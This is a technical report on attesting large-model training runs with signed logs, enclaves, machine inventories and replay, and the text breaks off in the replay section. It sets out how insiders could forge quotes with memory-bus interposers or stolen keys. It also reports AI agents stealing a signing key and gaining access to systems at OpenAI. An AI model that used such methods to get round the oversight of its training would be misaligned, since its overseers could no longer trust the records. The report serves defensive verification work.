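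*Attesting LLM Pipelines* focuses on how a company should use the records. It proposes a gate that every model or dataset must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks signatures and in-toto statements where they exist, scans for malicious code, then admits, quarantines or blocks the item. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned outside model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing.

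The four-page paper describes a plan, with nothing built and no overhead measured. It proposes to test the gate on known attacks and to count how often it holds up harmless files, because staff who get too many false alarms will ask for exceptions. The paper also says that the gate can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor. Its most useful idea for an internal developer is the check before training, because training can use models and datasets made outside the company.

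### What each insider can still do

A level 3 record stops a recipe author from training on one dataset and reporting another. An author who gets poisoned data approved can still train on it, and the record will be accurate. SLSA's separate rules for source code, at their strictest, require review by two people, but they don't protect against colluding reviewers or a reviewer who approves a change without reading it.

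Authors can also exploit the fact that the platform records a job without checking its arithmetic. Level 3 allows a job to contact outside machines. Suppose reviewers missed a line in the approved code that downloads a finished model and saves it as the output. The platform will correctly record the approved code, the approved dataset, and the hash of a model that was never trained on that dataset. Cutting the job off from the network would block this particular trick.

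System administrators can tamper with a run without going through a reviewer. If one of them inserts fifty updates on other data into the middle of the example run, the platform still signs a statement that links the approved recipe to the final weights, and outside witnesses still countersign the log. The statement is false even though all the signatures are valid. An administrator who can use the platform's key could also sign a statement about a job that never ran.

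Once the hash of the final weights is in a witnessed log, it is harder for the same administrator to change the weights undetected. The changed file would not match the logged hash, and a new statement to cover it would be a second entry for the same model, which a monitor can notice. A company can extend this protection to the training run by logging each of the 200 saved states as soon as it is written. If every entry lists the previous state as its input, a missing segment leaves a gap in the log. The log does not show extra updates within a segment, but the administrator can no longer rewrite the saved states afterwards to hide them.

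The timing matters in the same way for a data-centre technician. Altering a drive after the platform has hashed its contents will cause a mismatch, but a technician who can alter the weights in memory before the hash is taken gets a valid record of the altered version. Records signed by the processor are meant to close this gap, but they require trust in hardware that the technician can physically access.

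Executives can order staff to train a model outside the platform, leaving no record. Witnesses can confirm that nothing has been removed from a log, but not that every training run was entered in it. The unrecorded model stands out only if something requires a record, for example if the company's servers won't load models without one. Executives can also openly approve a harmful recipe, and SLSA does not address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. But they can't easily rewrite the log later. The company could destroy the log and every copy, but an altered version would contradict the root that the witnesses last signed.

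An AI agent can do whatever its account allows, so the main question is whether it has its own account. Sigstore can issue certificates to automated jobs as well as to people. If agents sign under their own identities, the log separates their work from that of the employees who started them. The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI showed that agents can also steal a signing key. If verifiers accept only signatures that appear in the log, an agent with a stolen key has to log every signature it wants accepted, and the key's owner has a chance to see the entries.

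### Why keep records that can be false?

Signed records and logs take little computation or storage. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte a second, hashing all 168 terabytes of saved states in the example run takes about 47 core-hours, which is trivial for a cluster that can train a model of 70 billion parameters. The 200 hashes take up 6,400 bytes. Most of the expense is engineers' time, because they have to move every job onto a shared platform and keep exceptions rare.

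A witnessed log also forces an attacker to plan ahead, because any false statement has to be ready when the platform makes the record. Without such a log, an administrator can alter a model months after training and edit its history to match. The false statement also stays in the log, where investigators can compare it with door records, login histories and the saved states. A dishonest employee has to expect that this evidence will outlast a change of management or a falling-out with an accomplice.

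If investigators find a false statement, the signature narrows the suspects to the people who could have used the signing key. If the key is tied to one employee's identity, the suspects may be only that employee and whoever runs the identity provider. If it is the platform's own key, they include every administrator who could access it.

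## Can an enclave vouch for a training run?

A signed record's weak point is its key, because an administrator who can reach it can sign a false record. An enclave keeps the key inside the processor, which signs only for software it has loaded and isolated itself. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine can still stop the job, but can't alter it undetected or sign for a job that never ran.

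### How a job gets its quote

Intel's server version of this technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so a company can move ordinary training code into it with few changes. The host's control software, the hypervisor, still starts and stops the virtual machine and handles its disk and network traffic. But the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has.

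Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, set out how a job in such a virtual machine produces evidence:

1. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine from an image, a file that holds its operating system and programs. Intel's trusted software layer, the TDX module, hashes the image before launch.
2. The job reads and hashes its inputs, trains the model, and hashes the final weights.
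3. The job passes these hashes to the TDX module, along with the name of the operation and a challenge, a value that shows the evidence is fresh. The processor puts them in a report with the hash of the image and adds a code that only the same processor can compute.
4. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks that code and signs the report. The signed report is a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge. It then compares the hash of the image with the approved value, and the other hashes with those in the approved recipe.

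An enclave can prevent or detect much of the tampering that signed records miss during training. Suppose an administrator wants to insert fifty updates on other data into the example run. Changing the training program would change the image's hash, and feeding the job other data would change the data's hash. The processor blocks or detects attempts to edit the weights in memory from outside the enclave.

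### Bringing in the GPU

The first systems of this kind could not protect large models. Laminator, which Duddu, Gunn and Asokan presented in 2024, ran a whole training job inside an SGX enclave, an older Intel design that isolates a single program. It hashed the job's inputs and outputs and put the hashes in a quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that this worked for classifiers that run on an ordinary processor, but that a language model needs graphics processors (GPUs) and more data than fits in the enclave.

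*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration that covered machines with GPUs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, built it with the startup Mithril Security. AICert used a trusted platform module, a security component that records hashes of a machine's firmware and system files as it starts. AICert added the inputs of a fine-tuning job and the final weights to this record. But a trusted platform module doesn't isolate the job, so someone who takes over the machine after it starts may be able to change the weights before AICert records them.

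AICert ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and covered only fine-tuning, and no outside party had audited it. A hash identifies the fine-tuning data without showing whether it is poisoned, so Aguirre and Millet claim too much when they say a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors. They list detecting poisoned data as future work.

NVIDIA's recent GPUs can join an Intel virtual machine's protected boundary. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own signed report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them. PAL\*M includes the GPU's report in its evidence, so a verifier can detect if the hypervisor assigned the job an unprotected GPU instead.

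The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes how data instead moves between them through a bounce buffer, a shared area of the host's memory. The sender encrypts the data and places it in the buffer, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. Data in the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted, since that memory is in the same package as the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt traffic between GPUs in the same machine, while the older Hopper generation does not.

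### Data that changes after the check

A training dataset may be too large for the virtual machine's protected memory. The Pile, a well-known text collection, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Training software therefore usually leaves the data on the host's disk and reads each record as needed. An administrator could let the job hash the approved dataset and then replace some records before the job reads them for training.

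Hashing each record as the job reads it is the obvious remedy, but an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time for the same dataset, because it depends on the order of the records and training programs read them in random order.

PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result for a collection of items in any order. If dᵢ is the record at position i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and h is a function that turns data into a number, the hash of a dataset with n records is

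H = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

where q is a large prime (2,048 bits in the prototype). The job multiplies in one factor for each record it reads. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, but a missing, repeated or altered record changes the product.

The position numbers prevent the host from changing the order of the training data. Suppose the host supplies record 12 when the job requests record 7, and record 7 when the job requests record 12. If the job hashed only the contents of each record, the product would be unchanged. Because it hashes the contents of record 12 together with the number 7, the result no longer matches.

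The final hash does not show the order in which the job requested the records. A company that wants to attest the order too should include the random seed that determines it in the settings, which PAL\*M also hashes. The method also requires the job to read every record exactly once. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, the structure used in transparency logs, with somewhat more overhead per record.

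### What PAL\*M costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues built their prototype on a TDX machine with one NVIDIA H100, a Hopper GPU, and ran each test five times. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a collection of books. With the data on disk, producing the evidence increased training time from 401 minutes to 425. When the data fitted in protected memory, one ordinary hash at the start was enough, and the evidence added about three seconds.

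They also fine-tuned three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and PAL\*M accounted for at most 2.3% of the total time. Its share was 8% to 11% when they evaluated these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with the questions stored on disk, and 4% to 11% in chat sessions of 50 prompts. The paper's headline figure is under 11% for common operations, but two of these results are slightly higher.

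PAL\*M slowed some other tasks much more. It took 38% to 43% of the total time when the job only processed or counted data on disk, and 46% to 66% when it attested a single prompt. The increase over the original time is larger than these percentages. At 66%, the prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15.

Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the job then does with it, so the relative overhead varies from job to job. It should be acceptable for a large training run. If each update in the example run reads 4,000 records, the run has to hash 80 million, which would take one processor core about 53 hours. Many cores can share the work by each hashing some of the records and then multiplying their results together.

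These figures exclude the enclave's own overhead because the comparison runs were already inside one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8% when running language models on an H100.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The attacker in their model controls the host and the network and can change, replay or invent messages. They confirmed that this attacker can't forge a quote, pass off an old one as new or change the job's inputs without the verifier noticing.

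This is good evidence that the protocol's design is sound. It doesn't rule out mistakes in the prototype's Python code or flaws in Intel's hardware. The model also treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single protected unit, so it assumes the connection between them is secure.

### Code that goes wrong after launch

A quote identifies the software the virtual machine started with. Suppose the approved image contains a library with a security flaw, and someone hides an attack on that flaw in a data file. When the job opens the file, the attacker's code runs inside the virtual machine and changes the weights before the job hashes them. The quote then contains the approved hash of the image and a correct hash of the altered weights. Researchers have found such flaws in widely used machine-learning software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow.

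Three of the PAL\*M researchers and a colleague proposed EVOLVE, a system for detecting this kind of interference (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*). It is meant to show that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote to its output.

Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the program so that all writes to memory go through a monitor, except writes to the stack, where a program keeps temporary variables. Indirect calls, where the code to run next is determined only while the program is running, also go through the monitor. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the quote covers it too.

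When a user requests an operation, such as a prediction from one of several models, the monitor lets only that operation write to the output. It blocks writes to the stored input and to its own memory, and records forbidden calls. Four flags show whether the operation started, finished, made only permitted writes, and made only permitted calls. The monitor puts the flags in the report with the input and output, and the verifier accepts the result only if all four are set.

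The researchers used F\*, a language for writing programs with mathematical proofs, to verify the monitor's individual checks, such as whether an address lies within a given range of memory. They did not verify the whole monitor.

The tests of EVOLVE used small classifiers, at most 29 megabytes, that answered requests without a GPU. With monitoring, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. The added delay was at most 1.9 milliseconds, because each monitored write adds only about half a microsecond. The relative slowdown was greatest for networks that did little computation between writes.

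EVOLVE can't yet protect the training of a language model. It runs programs without the ordinary operating system that NVIDIA's drivers require, and it can't detect writes on the GPU, where most of the training happens. The monitor's rules would also need to change, because they protect the input and output but don't count a write to the model's weights as a violation. Training constantly changes the weights, so the monitor would need a way to distinguish proper updates from improper ones.

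Until something like this exists, the safest course is probably to keep the image small by leaving out unneeded software, and to accept only data formats that can't carry code. The image should also have no remote login, since an administrator who can log in to the virtual machine doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Another option is to attest each application inside the virtual machine separately. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes such a system and reports that it did not slow down a language model already running in a confidential virtual machine.

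### Many GPUs and many machines

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA has released a confidential mode for machines with eight Hopper GPUs, and in June 2026 two companies that sell confidential computing published measurements of training on eight GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that enclaves suit small checks on a single GPU better than whole frontier runs, but its reason, that confidential mode did not support jobs on several GPUs, is out of date.

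An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that the overhead would be prohibitive. It examined a common arrangement in which each GPU processes part of a batch. The GPUs then exchange gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change, and combine them into one update. With n GPUs, each exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps, and at every step each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. GPT-2-XL, the largest model tested, needs 142 exchanges per update, so with four GPUs each one performs 142 × 6 × 2 = 1,704 cryptographic operations per update.

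On four GPUs, encryption made an update take 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. But Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own software, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs.

Measurements on real confidential-computing hardware are much lower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models with and without protection on the same machine. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two others and also tried LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

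| Source | GPUs | Job | Time compared with an unprotected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, with imitated encryption | GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 3.03 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 31 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | 1.22 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 31 billion parameters, LoRA | 1.48 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | 70 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | 1.27 times |
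| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | 70 billion parameters, LoRA | 1.42 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | 43 billion parameters, only part of the model active at a time | 1.11 times |

Verma and Drean reported lost throughput, which the table converts into time. They ran each job only once per mode, so small differences between their results may not mean much. The two teams also used different training software, which could explain part of the gap.

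Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown to encrypting traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt that traffic, and think the GPU's secure firmware adds a fixed delay to each operation. If they are right, training software could recover some of the lost time by using fewer, larger operations.

Neither team measured training across several machines. Normally, GPUs in different machines can exchange data over the network without passing it through the main processors. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors of both machines. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between a processor and a GPU in confidential mode.

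That speed might be bearable for the example run. If the eight GPUs in each machine share one copy of the model, each holds 17.5 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per parameter. Each GPU has to send and receive about twice that amount at every update to combine its gradients with those from other machines. This would take 3.5 seconds per update if data can flow at full speed in both directions at once and 7 seconds if it can't, which adds up to between 19 and 39 hours over 20,000 updates. A run that lasts several weeks could accommodate that. But this rough estimate leaves out the fixed time each message takes and any network delays, and spreading one copy of the model over several machines would create far more traffic.

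Evidence from many machines is also harder to check. A cluster of 4,096 GPUs, with eight to a machine, would produce quotes from 512 machines. The verifier also needs to know that those machines exchanged gradients only with each other, because a single outside machine could feed false gradients into every update. PAL\*M can combine the data hashes from several machines but leaves the handling of corrupted machines to future work.

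Newer hardware extends the boundary beyond one machine. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts all connections among the 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of an unencrypted system. Encrypting the whole rack would reduce the number of boundaries a large run has to cross, though a run on thousands of GPUs would still need dozens of racks.

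### Which insiders an enclave stops

AMD's equivalent of TDX is meant to protect against the hypervisor and anyone with full administrative access to it, but its design relies on trusting whoever physically hosts the running machines (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). In a company that owns its data centre, it would therefore protect against system administrators but not against technicians, who may be able to extract keys from the hardware.

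The protection against administrators is strong, but it depends on the chip's firmware. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who combined several firmware flaws in an early generation of AMD's chips to extract the secret behind the attestation keys, which let them forge reports. A verifier should therefore reject quotes from outdated firmware. Host software can also sometimes infer secrets from a program's timing or power use, and PAL\*M's analysis excludes such attacks.

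Restarts give an administrator another chance to tamper with the run. Long runs sometimes crash and resume from a saved state, which may be on a disk that the administrator controls. Before resuming, the job should check that the state's hash matches an earlier quote. PAL\*M hashes only the finished model, so a company would have to extend it to cover the optimiser's values. Producing a quote takes about a second, so one for each of the 200 segments would add only a few minutes to the example run, plus the time to hash the saved states.

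An enclave offers weak protection against recipe authors. An author who gets a malicious image approved receives a valid quote for it, because the processor checks only which image it loaded. The same applies to anyone who can alter the server that builds the image from reviewed code. A second team could catch that tampering by building the image on separate machines and comparing the hashes, provided every build produces identical files. As with signed records, an executive can approve a bad image or have staff train outside the enclave.

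An enclave's protection against AI agents depends on where the agents work. In July 2026, agents gained access at OpenAI to systems that supported virtual machines. That kind of access would let an agent stop a properly attested job but not secretly change it. An agent that can edit the job from inside the virtual machine is already past the enclave's boundary. A company that uses agents to watch its training runs could keep them outside the virtual machine and have the job send them its logs.

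Engineers too would have to work from outside the enclave, which may bother them more than a 13% slowdown. They could no longer log in to repair a failing run, and each code fix would need a new image. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed timing and profiling tools, because they could leak protected data, so engineers would have less information about why a run is slow.

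## Does physical access defeat the enclave?

AMD's enclaves depend on trust in whoever physically hosts the machines. In cloud computing, the host usually runs the hypervisor too. Asad and colleagues explain that the design assumes the host might use the hypervisor against its customers but won't attack the hardware.

Memory encryption defeats some physical attacks. Someone who pulls out a memory module and reads it elsewhere gets only scrambled data, and AMD's design also accounts for dishonest technicians who handle machines that aren't running. But AMD's and Intel's threat models exclude active tampering with a running machine, such as putting a device on the connection between the processor and its memory.

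The exclusion makes sense for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud provider. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, call it economically rational to trust the provider, because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. When an AI developer runs its own data centre, the company that wants to know whether its model is genuine also employs the technicians who could open the servers, and it has no hosting customers to lose. Even at a cloud provider, the argument applies less to staff than to the firm, because a technician with a grievance doesn't bear the firm's losses.

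### What the 2025 attacks yielded

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built an attack called WireTap, and a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one called Battering RAM. In October 2025, the Georgia Tech and Purdue group followed with TEE.fail (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave). All three attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

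The equipment is cheap. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the WireTap and Battering RAM devices at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven puts Battering RAM at under 50 euros. The TEE.fail set-up also cost under $1,000. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier work put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. Organisations that relied on enclaves had often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out these attacks.

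WireTap and Battering RAM work only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that this lets it attack the newest enclaves, including Intel's TDX, which PAL\*M uses.

The attacks exploit the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same scrambled result until the encryption key changes. If an address holds a 0, then a 1, then a 0 again, an observer can't read the values but can see that the last matches the first. Patterns like this can be enough to work out a secret key while the processor is using it. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up that protection on servers to support a terabyte.

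Physical access alone is not enough. Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the server's operating system, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes the Battering RAM attacker as having both privileged access and access to the motherboard. In an AI company, this would normally take a technician and an administrator working together, or one person with both jobs. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker needs the machine for only a short time, and that rogue employees, data-centre technicians or someone who tampers with memory modules before delivery could do the physical part.

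TEE.fail did the most damage to Intel's quotes. Intel certifies a provisioning key for each Intel server, and that key certifies the key that signs quotes. Chuang and colleagues recovered provisioning keys from machines that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then make their own signing keys and produce valid quotes for any software, on any computer, without an enclave.

With such a key, an attacker can fine-tune a copy of the approved model on ordinary machines, without interfering with the training job, and then sign a quote that contains the hashes of the approved image, the approved data and the altered weights. The attacker also has to answer the verifier's challenge in place of the real job, which an administrator could arrange by redirecting network traffic. The verifier then finds a valid signature and the right hashes.

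Evidence from the GPU doesn't expose the forgery. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service collects evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU independently. The virtual machine is supposed to confirm which GPU it is using, but here no protected virtual machine exists to do so. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it were their own. They did this with two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, and both passed attestation while running with no protection.

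AMD's newest processors did somewhat better. They hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it, and TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. TEE.fail did not report recovering AMD's attestation key, which is held in a separate security processor on the chip. Losing a program's own key can still be serious, because a thief with the key to one stage of an Atlas pipeline, for example, could sign false records. Battering RAM did break attestation on AMD machines with DDR4 memory, even with every patch installed.

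None of these devices reaches the memory inside the GPU's package, so an attacker can't use them to directly edit weights there during an update. Forging the quote is probably easier.

### How the manufacturers responded

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of affected server processors and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD had given the Battering RAM team the same answer.

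Existing chips will probably stay vulnerable. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption through an update, so a full repair needs new hardware.

The manufacturers have still blocked some physical attacks. After BadRAM, a 2024 attack from the KU Leuven team, AMD added a memory check when the machine starts and put the result in its attestation reports. Battering RAM evades that check because its device can behave normally until the check is over. In December 2025 AMD released patches for another physical attack, which could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the patches defence in depth and lists a corresponding marker in the attestation report. A company that uses AMD machines should reject any report that doesn't show both the memory check and the patch, since doing so takes almost no effort.

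### A key seed stolen through software

On one older generation of AMD processors, an administrator doesn't need a technician's help to extract the root seed, the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it using software alone from EPYC Milan, the first generation to support AMD's current enclaves. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, and a system administrator may have both.

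AMD had designed the keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, if s is the seed and h is a hash function, firmware version v, a number from 0 to 255, receives the value

kᵥ = h²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s)

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash. Version 11's value, hashed once more, gives version 10's. Newer firmware can therefore compute the values for older versions, but older firmware can't compute those for newer ones. Anyone who has the seed can compute them all.

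This undermines the usual advice to reject reports from outdated firmware, because a forger with the seed can sign a report for the latest version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that current firmware prevents. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. That doesn't help much against an insider who can reinstall the old firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a developer can avoid it by keeping Milan machines out of any cluster whose reports it relies on.

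### One key against a whole fleet

Many verifiers accept a quote from any genuine, up-to-date processor, so the stolen key doesn't have to come from the company's own data centre. An employee could buy a second-hand server, extract its key at home and use it to sign quotes for training that never took place in an enclave. If the company's cluster has 512 machines and the verifier never compares their identities, this one key could sign for all of them.

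Chuang and colleagues found a live example in Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts confidential. Every machine in the network stores the same master key in its enclave. The researchers could obtain that key, and with it the whole network's secrets, by extracting a private key from a single machine's enclave. For the same reason, an AI developer should not give every machine in a cluster the same signing key.

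A fixed inventory of machines makes a stolen key much less useful. The manufacturer's certificate links each processor's attestation key to a unique identifier. If the company records the identifiers when it installs the machines, the verifier can reject quotes from any other chip and accept each listed chip only once per segment. An attacker then has to steal a key from one of the 512 machines, and can forge only that machine's evidence. AMD also offers cloud providers a key that doesn't reveal which chip signed a report, so a company that rents AMD machines should ask for reports signed with the chip's own key.

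One forged machine out of 512 can still feed false gradients into every update. If it also saves the final checkpoint, it can substitute altered weights and sign a quote for them. If every machine holds a full copy of the model, the company can prevent this substitution by having all 512 hash the final weights and sign the result, then investigating any disagreement. False gradients are harder to detect this way because they change every copy equally.

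The inventory also needs protection. Machines in a large cluster fail regularly, and an administrator who registers replacements could add a server whose key has already been stolen. Someone who buys a retired machine could extract its key and sign as if the server were still in the cluster. If the company recorded each inventory change in a witnessed log, the safety team could compare it with purchase and disposal records. If the company also logs each segment's quote as soon as it arrives, someone who steals a key after the run can't replace the earlier quotes without contradicting the log.

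### Showing where a machine is

An inventory works well when the verifier already knows which machines to expect, but an outside auditor or cloud customer usually doesn't. *Proof of Cloud* addresses this by combining the enclave's quote with evidence from a trusted platform module, the security component that AICert relied on.

The cloud provider certifies a key in the module. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor and the module both record parts of the same software. The protocol compares and links the two records so that a verifier can tell whether they came from the same physical machine. An attacker who runs a job at home but submits evidence from a machine at the provider should fail this test. Rezabek and colleagues proved this for a mathematical model in which the host's software is malicious, and built a prototype on Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX. The protocol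 doesn't work on AMD's enclaves, which lack the running measurements the comparison needs.

The verifier now has to trust the provider's certificates and physical security, as well as Intel. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, which is reasonable if the developer rents its machines. If the developer owns the data centre, it would issue the certificates itself, and a board that suspects its own executives would learn only that the company says the machine is in its building.

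*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler system that needs no extra security component. An organisation reads each processor's identifier and puts it in a certificate signed with its own key. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then compares the identifier in the quote or the manufacturer's certificates with the one in the organisation's certificate. This lets outsiders check the fixed inventory. The organisation can also cancel a certificate as soon as it retires a machine or suspects theft, without waiting for the manufacturer.

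Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking per quote on Intel TDX. If all 512 machines produced a quote for each of the example run's 200 segments, checking the 102,400 quotes would add about nine minutes. Sakurai contrasts the 5 milliseconds with the roughly 550 milliseconds that a physical platform module takes to sign its evidence in Rezabek and colleagues' system. The difference hardly matters for training, because the machines can sign in parallel and each would spend less than two minutes signing over the whole run. The stronger argument for TEE Anchor is that it works with processors from several manufacturers and avoids the security flaws that platform modules have had.

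TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The system stops an employee from using a server at home, but if a technician steals a key inside the data centre, the forged quote will match a valid company certificate. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a similar system that Sakurai describes, has the same limit. Intel proposed it as a response to physical attacks, but the owner is still responsible for guarding the machine.

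Several organisations in the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper, jointly maintain a signed, append-only registry that matches processors to their physical locations. To register a machine, members may visit it and fit a tamper-evident radio tag, and new entries need a majority vote. Sakurai considers this too costly for an organisation that trusts itself, but outside witnesses may be worth the expense for a developer that has to convince sceptical directors or auditors. A visit only shows where a machine was that day, so later protection depends on the tags and on someone checking them.

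### Outside hosts and locked cages

A developer can also have an outside provider host the machines. This restores the separation that AMD and Intel assume, because the technicians no longer work for the developer. An executive at the developer who wanted a forged quote would have to recruit the provider's staff or evade them.

The developer then must trust the provider to screen its employees and to refuse improper requests from a customer that may be paying it billions of dollars. Some providers also invest in AI developers or compete with them. A government could pressure the provider without the developer knowing. Hosting with an outsider makes most sense when directors worry more about their own executives than about these risks, and when the provider's contract requires it to report unusual requests directly to the board or an auditor.

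Physical safeguards are useful in either type of data centre. A locked cage limits who can reach the machines, cameras record what people do there, and a two-person rule stops anyone working on a machine alone. These measures suit this attack well because somebody has to open a particular server and attach a device to it. The server may drop out of the cluster during this work, so security staff could compare each outage with repair tickets, door records and video, and have a second person inspect the memory modules before the machine rejoins.

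However, an attacker could use a routine repair as cover. A technician with a genuine ticket to replace faulty memory has a reason to open the server, and a colleague watching from the end of the aisle might not recognise an interposer. The colleague needs to know what the inside of the machine should look like and have permission to stop the work. The company also has to trust whoever runs the badge system, stores the video and approves exceptions.

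Cages don't prevent attacks before delivery. Someone could fit a device to a memory module in transit, or extract a server's key before selling it. Inspecting modules on arrival addresses the first risk. For the second, Sakurai suggests that before the machine enters service, the company reset the stored information that a previous owner could use to forge quotes. Intel's older SGX technology supports this kind of reset. The company should add the machine to its inventory only after the reset.

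### A lone technician or the whole company

A technician acting alone would need the device, the skill to use it, and control of the server's software, which technicians don't normally have. After the key is stolen, someone still has to train an altered model, put it where the company keeps approved weights, and get the forged quote to the verifier. With a fixed inventory, two-person entry, and administrators who have no access to the machine room, the attack takes at least two or three people working together. Enclaves therefore remain worthwhile after TEE.fail for a company worried mainly about individual employees.

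Those safeguards don't work against a company that sends its own technicians. Executives can order two people into the cage together, give them administrators' passwords, describe the work as maintenance and choose who reviews the camera footage. They can also add machines to the inventory and sign TEE Anchor certificates for them, and all the resulting evidence will be valid.

Chuang and colleagues tested a similar situation in BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX so that users don't have to trust the machines' operators. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected. A board that relies on quotes from the company's own data centre is in much the same position as those users, because the company operates the machines.

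The board can improve that position by moving the machines to an outside host, or by giving outsiders control of the cages and the inventory. If it does neither, a valid quote is good evidence that an administrator didn't cheat, but weak evidence that the company's leadership didn't. The board would then need evidence that doesn't depend on a trusted chip, such as replayed training or a cryptographic proof.

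## Can replaying parts of the run expose a hidden change?

In a replay, a verifier repeats part of the run on other machines and compares the result with the saved states, so the method doesn't need a trusted chip. It can expose a change regardless of how someone made it, because editing a script, using a stolen password or attaching a device to a memory module can all leave weights that the recorded training would not have produced.

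### The steps of a replay

For the example run, the company would take these steps:

1. Before training, the training team hashes the recipe, including the data order and seeds, and enters the hash in a witnessed log.
2. Every 100 updates, the cluster saves the full training state and logs its hash.
3. Once the hashes are in the log, the verifier draws some of the 200 segments at random.
4. For each one, the verifier fetches the starting state and the data and checks them against the logged hashes.
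5. The verifier repeats the 100 updates on machines that the suspect doesn't control.
6. The verifier hashes the resulting state and compares it with the hash logged for the end of the segment.

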